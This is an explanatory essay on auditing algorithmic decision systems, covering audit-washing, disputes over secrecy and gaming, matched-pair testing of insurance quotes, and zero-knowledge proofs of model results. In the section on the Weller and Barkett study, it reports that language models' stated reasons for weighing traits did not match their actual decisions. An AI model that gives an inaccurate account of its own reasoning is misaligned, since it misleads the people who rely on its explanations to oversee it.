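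A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which supports well-designed audits, describes how the US Federal Trade Commission requires companies that have violated privacy to obtain outside assessments. One assessment suggested that Google's compliance was perfect, although courts had ruled against its services several times in the same period. These assessments measure a company against its own goals instead of an outside standard. An audit that checked only whether the benefits tool is 94.4% accurate would have much the same flaw.

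Established standards and qualified auditors are also too scarce. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, write that auditors of algorithms have no agreed procedures and no official certification. These researchers work at a firm that carries out audits under the New York law, so they have first-hand knowledge of the problem but would also gain from more demand for audits. Some New York employers may have posted no audit results because they were still looking for an auditor.

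To save time, Lam and colleagues propose that the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence. They argue that this may also make auditors more impartial, because they would not be judging their own tests. This division of labour is sensible if the auditor can demand more tests or repeat some of them. Otherwise, even an honest auditor may approve a test that left out the hardest cases.

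Suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk systems and 50 teams of auditors, each able to examine ten systems thoroughly in a year. If the law requires a yearly audit of every system, each audit can get only half the time it needs. The country could instead order thorough audits of the 300 systems whose owners gain most from errors, such as insurers' coverage tools, and of 200 others chosen at random. Any owner might then face an audit, and the random sample would show how common serious faults are among the other 700 systems.

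New York's experience supports the critics only in part. Employers could decide whether the law applied to them, they had more to lose by publishing a bad result than by withholding it, and the city seldom checked. These faults in the law's design and enforcement would have weakened it even if every auditor had been excellent. The law's results don't show what compulsory audits could achieve without those faults.

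A random check could also catch systems that their owners have wrongly rated as low-risk. If one in ten of the 155 systems in the lowest category belonged in a higher one, and the Dutch auditors had examined 50 of the 155 at random, they would almost certainly have picked at least one of these.

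## Testing a system whose owner keeps it secret

The Dutch auditors could examine 50 systems at random because the law lets them into government offices. Most outsiders have no such right. A vendor or agency can turn them away by saying that its system is a trade secret or that people would cheat if they knew how it worked. Outsiders then have to judge whether the secrecy is justified and find out what they can without breaking it.

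### Why an owner may want secrecy

*Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that courts and regulators should not simply accept an owner's reasons for secrecy. The paper borrows from economics the idea of a principal who relies on an agent to act for them, as a homeowner relies on a builder. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does.

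Cofone and Strandburg start from the premise that people who design or use decision systems are agents of the public. This is clear for a benefits agency, which gets its powers from statute. It is less clear for a private lender or employer, but Cofone and Strandburg think that legal duties, such as the duty not to discriminate, make a firm the public's agent for certain purposes. A lender could accept that and still deny that it owes the public anything beyond those duties. The premise therefore supports disclosure about discrimination more strongly than disclosure about a private firm's model in general.

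Agents also have their own interests. They may make too little effort when outsiders can't see how easily they could do better, or concentrate on avoiding the errors that get them blamed. An official who decides on pretrial release, for example, may worry more about one released defendant who reoffends than about many who are jailed needlessly. Software does not remove these motives, because people still choose the data, the target and the threshold.

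Secrecy hides those choices, so an agent who has made them badly has a reason to want it. Such an agent is unlikely to admit to careless work and will instead cite the risk of cheating or copying, which is sometimes real. An outsider who hears only that argument can't tell whether the agent is honest or self-serving, so Cofone and Strandburg look for evidence in the system's errors.

### What lopsided errors can reveal

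An error profile gives the rate of each kind of error, overall and for each group. It can reveal problems that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If a system misjudges 3% of one group and 35% of another, and the second group makes up 22% of applicants, its overall error rate is only about 10%.

The profile can also show whose interests a threshold serves. The benefits agency's accuracy was the same at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, but the lower one flagged 500 more honest claims. If the agency had to publish its number of false flags, a claimants' group could ask why it accepted so many, even without knowing anything about the model.

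Cofone and Strandburg see little cause for suspicion when a system makes few errors of either kind in every group. A system that makes many errors of both kinds needs a justification, although a rough rule may be good enough if a better one would cost more than the errors do. For systems in between, they look for errors that are mostly of one kind or mostly affect one group.

Lopsided errors justify questions but do not prove bad faith. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison, and a food-aid programme may rightly prefer paying some ineligible families to turning away hungry ones. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require the owner to explain the pattern, and to disclose more, in stages, only if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

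One weakness of the approach is that when fraud is rare, false flags will outnumber missed frauds even if the tool is equally accurate on honest and fraudulent claims. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a tool that misjudges 5% of each kind would flag 490 honest claims and miss 10 frauds. An outsider should therefore compare error rates as well as counts.

The owner usually also calculates the profile, often from its own test data. Cofone and Strandburg reply that owners are best placed to do this and should have to follow good practice, even if the result is approximate. But a lender can't calculate its rate of wrongful refusals unless it approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Cofone and Strandburg also go too far in suggesting that one can reasonably conclude that a system is unbiased if its profiles are equal, because the records that define an error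 may be biased.

### Would applicants cheat?

Gaming a system means changing what it measures without changing what it is supposed to measure. Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only under four conditions. The measure must be a loose enough proxy for the goal. Applicants must be able to change the disclosed facts, and they must find it worthwhile to do so. The change must also improve an applicant's result without making the applicant more deserving of it.

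They give the example of a charity that wants to hire people who care about community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely announce this, because hardly anyone would do so much just to get the job. If it looks for a single ten-hour stint, many people could easily fake their commitment, but that would be a poor test even if it were secret. Good measures are usually hard to game for the same reason that they are good. An exception is a measure that works by coincidence, such as police identifying gang members by who visits a certain building, which the gang can evade by meeting somewhere else.

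*When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), an essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert in The Regulatory Review, takes the risk of gaming more seriously. Once people understood how credit scores worked, an industry emerged to raise scores without making borrowers any more reliable, and much the same happened with search engines. The essay recommends withholding detailed criteria from applicants when they have strong incentives to game the system, can work out how their answers affect the result, and are judged by a measure that differs from the actual goal. In those cases, it recommends giving regulators access to the system instead.

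With the benefits tool, both sides can be right about different parts of the system. If claimants knew that the margin was $200, some could hide $199 of income a month, so the agency has a reason to keep the number secret. But it has no similar reason to hide that it compares monthly income with one-twelfth of the yearly total. A fruit picker can't change when the harvest falls, and if she knew the rule, she could explain why it should not apply to her.

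### Would rivals copy it?

The usual argument for trade secrets is that companies would invest less in new products if competitors could copy them immediately. Cofone and Strandburg find this unconvincing for a system that an agency builds itself or orders to its own specification, because the public has already paid for the work. The argument is stronger for a product that a vendor developed at its own risk and sells to many customers.

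A trade secret is not supposed to last forever. Competitors may take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. They can rarely do this with a decision system, because the owner uses it in private and may be the only one with the data behind it. A secret that cost little to create can therefore last much longer than the owner needs to recover the investment.

Secrecy also can't reward good work if buyers can't recognise it. The benefits agency that bought a tool based on the claim that it was "94.4% accurate" could not tell whether a competitor's tool was better. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the case for secrecy is strongest for very good systems, and that owners of bad ones have little worth copying. An outsider needs a system's error profile to tell which kind it is.

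### Different information for different people

Cofone and Strandburg answer both defences by arguing that disclosure need not be all or nothing. An owner could publish its error rates, its sources of data and the outcome it predicts, while showing the code and the weights only to auditors, a regulator or a court. A judge can order the other side's experts not to pass on what they see. The owner could also give selected researchers access for certain kinds of test only. The benefits agency could publish its error rates, tell claimants about the one-twelfth rule, and show the margin only to an auditor.

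The Regulatory Review agrees on most of this, but it would have owners report large differences between groups only to regulators, not to the public. The risk of gaming does not justify that restriction, because an applicant cannot learn how to get a loan from knowing that a lender wrongly refuses 12% of one group and 6% of another.

The essay proposes to remedy weak enforcement by strengthening regulators, but publication also lets other people notice what a regulator misses. The state comptroller's staff used New York City's published hiring audits to find problems the regulator had missed. Cofone and Strandburg accept that auditors and regulators may serve their own interests, and that whoever pays for an audit can influence it.

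Some owners also say that their model is too complex for anyone to understand. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that a tester can check whether such a model's outputs are reliable without being able to explain them. They also warn that a poor explanation can make people trust bad advice. Their paper is a short policy argument with no data, but it fits the evidence on the hospital score, where the researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patients' health.

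### Sending in matched applicants

An outsider who can only submit applications can still learn a good deal about a system by sending in pairs that differ in one trait. If the system treats the two differently, that trait is the likely reason. Car insurance suits this method because anyone can ask for a quote.

In 2020, Fabris and colleagues entered about 2,000 made-up driver profiles on an Italian price-comparison site and collected quotes from nine companies, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Some drivers born in Laos would have paid up to €1,000 more than similar drivers born in Milan. A team that included three of the original researchers repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, *Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025).

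Prices can change between two queries for reasons unrelated to the driver. The researchers therefore sent the queries in random order and included pairs of identical queries. The table compares the cheapest quote for each member of a pair.

| What differed | Pairs within €5 of each other | Median difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | €0 | €7 |
| Woman instead of man | 89% | €0 | €4 |
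| Born in Naples instead of Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 |
| Lives in Naples instead of Milan | 31% | €147 | €367 |

The identical pairs show why the comparison needs a baseline. Nearly all of them matched, but a few differed by so much that the average difference was €7, more than the average difference between women and men. Even so, 11% of the pairs of a woman and a man differed by more than €5, compared with 2% of the identical pairs, so sex seems to have affected some quotes, in both directions. Insurers in the European Union may not use sex to set prices.

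The birthplace results are much too large and consistent to be noise, so they are strong evidence that birthplace changes what a driver pays on this site. They do not by themselves prove a breach of the law, because European rules forbid surcharges based on nationality, and an Italian citizen may have been born in Morocco. Part of the gap may come from insurers that did not offer a quote, since one company quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco. The audit also can't show whether any of the price differences match differences in the cost of claims.

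Rondina and colleagues used only one comparison site. It blocked their automated queries, so they had to enter some by hand and test fewer traits than they might have. An audit like this depends on access that the owner can restrict at any time.

### How many applications a test needs

Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 45% of another. A tester who sends separate applicants from each group, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many in each:

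n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With approval rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the required sample is about 1,560 per group. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many.

The tester needs far fewer applications if the system always gives the same answer to the same application. The tester can then submit each application twice, changing only one trait, so differences in income or debts between the two groups no longer obscure the result. How many pairs the tester needs depends on whether changing the trait always shifts the answer in the same direction.

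| How the tester compares the groups | Total applications |
|---|---|
| Separate applicants, 50% and 45% approved | 3,120 |
| Pairs, where the trait loses approval for 10% and gains it for 5% | About 940 |
| Pairs, where the trait loses approval for 5% and gains it for nobody | About 320 |

In the last case, testing 59 pairs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision. One changed decision is enough to prove that the trait can matter, provided nothing else has changed. The larger numbers of pairs are needed to show that the trait harms one group more often than it helps.

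### Working out what a model weighs

A tester with a large set of decisions can also estimate how much weight a system gives to each fact about a case. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) did this for language models. They fitted one statistical model to an organisation's past decisions and another to the language model's decisions on the same cases, then compared the language model's weights against the organisation's.

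Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If a bank gives income a weight of 3 and savings a weight of 1, a model with weights of 6 and 2 scores 1, and a model with weights of 1 and 3 scores 0.6.

Ten language models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 on 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Models whose weights were closer to the court's were usually more accurate. The five models tested on 600 German credit records, half of them rated good risks, scored close to zero or below. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of these applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%, so a bank that compared only accuracy would not have seen that DeepSeek-v3.2 would refuse almost everyone.

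The German decisions had given weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers, so copying them more closely would not necessarily have been an improvement. When Weller and Barkett gave the models the weight the bank had put on each fact, the models relied more on ordinary financial facts but not on sex or foreign-worker status. The researchers also found that the importance a model reported giving to such traits did not match its decisions. A tester should therefore examine what a system does instead of asking it for its reasons.

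The study used historical records, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. The method also assumes that a simple weighted sum describes the decisions reasonably well, and it can't detect the effect of a fact the researchers did not record. Testing with matched pairs avoids both problems, but the tester has to be able to choose the inputs.

### What outside queries miss

The tester has to choose the right trait to change. Changing the claimant's sex would reveal nothing about the benefits tool, which ignores it. The tester could instead submit two claimants who each earn $24,000 a year, one earning $2,000 every month and the other $6,000 in each of four months. With a margin of less than $2,000, the tool would flag only the second, even if both had declared all their income. Ten more well-chosen queries would be enough to find any margin between $0 and $1,024 to the nearest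 dollar, because each can rule out half of the remaining values.

More complicated systems are harder to test thoroughly. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, and 7,680 queries would cover less than 1% of them. If 3,000 random queries reveal no fault, the tester can be 95% confident only that the system fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases. Changing one trait at a time also misses discrimination through a proxy, such as postcode for ethnicity.

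Testing a system with made-up applicants can show that it treats two people differently, but seldom which decision was right, because made-up applicants never repay a loan or commit fraud. An owner who recognises a test may also handle it differently from live cases.

The Markup and Consumer Reports studied a "retention model" at the insurer Allstate that queries from made-up new customers could not have found, because it adjusted the prices of existing customers. In 2013 Allstate asked Maryland's regulators to approve the model. After they asked questions, it submitted thousands of pages, including data that insurers usually keep as a trade secret. The regulators rejected the plan. Years later, reporters found a 1,101-page table in the public filings that showed how the plan would have affected all 93,000 of Allstate's customers in the state, according to The Markup's *Investigations and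 Tools*.

The Markup (2020) concluded that the apparently complex model simply produced a "suckers list" of big spenders from whom the company could squeeze more money. Other states had already approved the model. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers 1 Billion* (2022) reports that most states require car insurance prices to reflect only the risk of claims, and that regulators in 18 states and Washington, D.C., have explicitly banned charging people more because they are unlikely to switch insurers. The Maryland table is direct evidence of what Allstate planned for each customer, which reporters could not have obtained by collecting quotes. But they could analyse the table only because a regulator had demanded it and the filing was public.

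### Running the test on the owner's machines

An owner that won't release its records may agree to run an outsider's test itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The owner describes what its files contain and provides invented records in the same format. The tester writes a program that works on the invented records, and the owner checks that the program won't reveal anything about individuals. The owner then runs it on the real files and sends back the totals.

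For the benefits tool, the program could count how many honest and fraudulent claims the tool had flagged in each group. The tester would then get an error profile based on live cases, which queries can't provide, and the claimants' files and the margin would stay inside the agency.

Totals can still reveal personal information. If the tool flagged 23 people in a group of 100, but only 22 when one person is left out of the count, that person was flagged. The owner can refuse to report on small groups or add a little random error to each total, but both make it harder to study minorities. An essay in The Regulatory Review proposes an arrangement for decision systems similar to the US Census Bureau's secure research centres, where approved researchers work with confidential data that they can't take away.

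The main weakness of remote testing is that the tester has to trust the owner to run the right program on complete files. Comparing totals with published figures, such as the number of claims the agency paid last year, may catch a missing batch. Some processors can also sign a statement of which program they ran, but the statement doesn't show whether the files were complete, and the tester then has to trust the processor's maker.

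### Inspection by a regulator

A regulator with legal powers can demand the original files instead of relying on what the owner chooses to provide. It can compare the code with the law, draw its own random sample of decisions and question the people who chose the threshold. It can also order changes, as the European Central Bank did after inspecting banks' risk models.

Full access to a model does not make it easy to judge. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) describes a regulator who has to decide whether a complex model reflects sensible choices or the owner's own interests. Its example is a lender that understates credit risk in its model so that it can borrow more. The regulator can't detect this from the model's complexity, since a model built in good faith may be just as complex. Comparing the predictions with actual defaults, as researchers did for the German banks, is a better test.

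Inspectors need to understand both the software and the field in which the institution uses it, and few people know enough about both. Cofone and Strandburg think expert agencies are best suited to checking private companies. Independent auditors could check public bodies as well, if someone monitors who funds the auditors. Regulators also need to use the powers they have, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not do when it investigated Robodebt.

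### Proving a result without showing the model

A four-step cryptographic procedure makes it possible to check an owner's calculations without seeing the model or trusting the owner to report them honestly.

1. **Commit.** The owner puts the model file and a long random number through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so the owner can't later swap the model unnoticed. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could try the one-twelfth rule with every plausible margin until the strings matched.

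2. **Compute.** The tester sends in test cases after the owner has published the string. The owner runs the model on them and reports the result. Individual answers could give away the margin, so the owner of the benefits tool might report only the total number of wrong flags.

3. **Prove.** The owner's software turns the calculation into equations. If *d* is a claimant's declared monthly income, *y* the yearly total and *k* the secret margin, the tool flags a claim when |12*d* − *y*| > 12*k*. The owner has to show that it knows a value of *k* that matches the published string and produces the reported total. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing *k*.

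4. **Check.** The tester runs a short program on the published string, the test cases, the reported result and the proof. The program accepts the proof only if they all fit together.

Many proof systems turn the calculation into polynomials (sums of powers such as *x*² + 3*x*) that are equal only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *n* can agree at no more than *n* points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail a check at a point chosen at random. If the degree is a million and there are about 10⁷⁷ points to choose from, the chance of missing the difference is at most about one in 10⁷¹. In practice, the guarantee also depends on the hash function and the software being sound.

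Proving a calculation takes much more work than doing it. In 2020, Zhang, Fang and colleagues needed about 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 test cases. Large language models take far longer. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a single machine would need about 104 days for 10,000 test cases. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times as fast as a leading system from the year before. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the simple rules and scoring formulas that many agencies and lenders use.

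The proof covers the calculation but not the quality of the test data. A vendor that left the hardest claims out of its test file could still produce a valid proof that the tool is 94.4% accurate. The proof would also be valid if investigators had wrongly recorded honest claimants as frauds. A proof about test cases also does not show which model the agency uses on real claimants. To show that, the agency would have to attach a proof to each live decision, and even then the proof would not show whether the agency had entered the claimant's income correctly.

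An auditor could close some of these gaps by drawing real claims at random after the owner has committed to a model and having independent investigators decide which are fraudulent. The investigators would probably cost much more than the cryptography.
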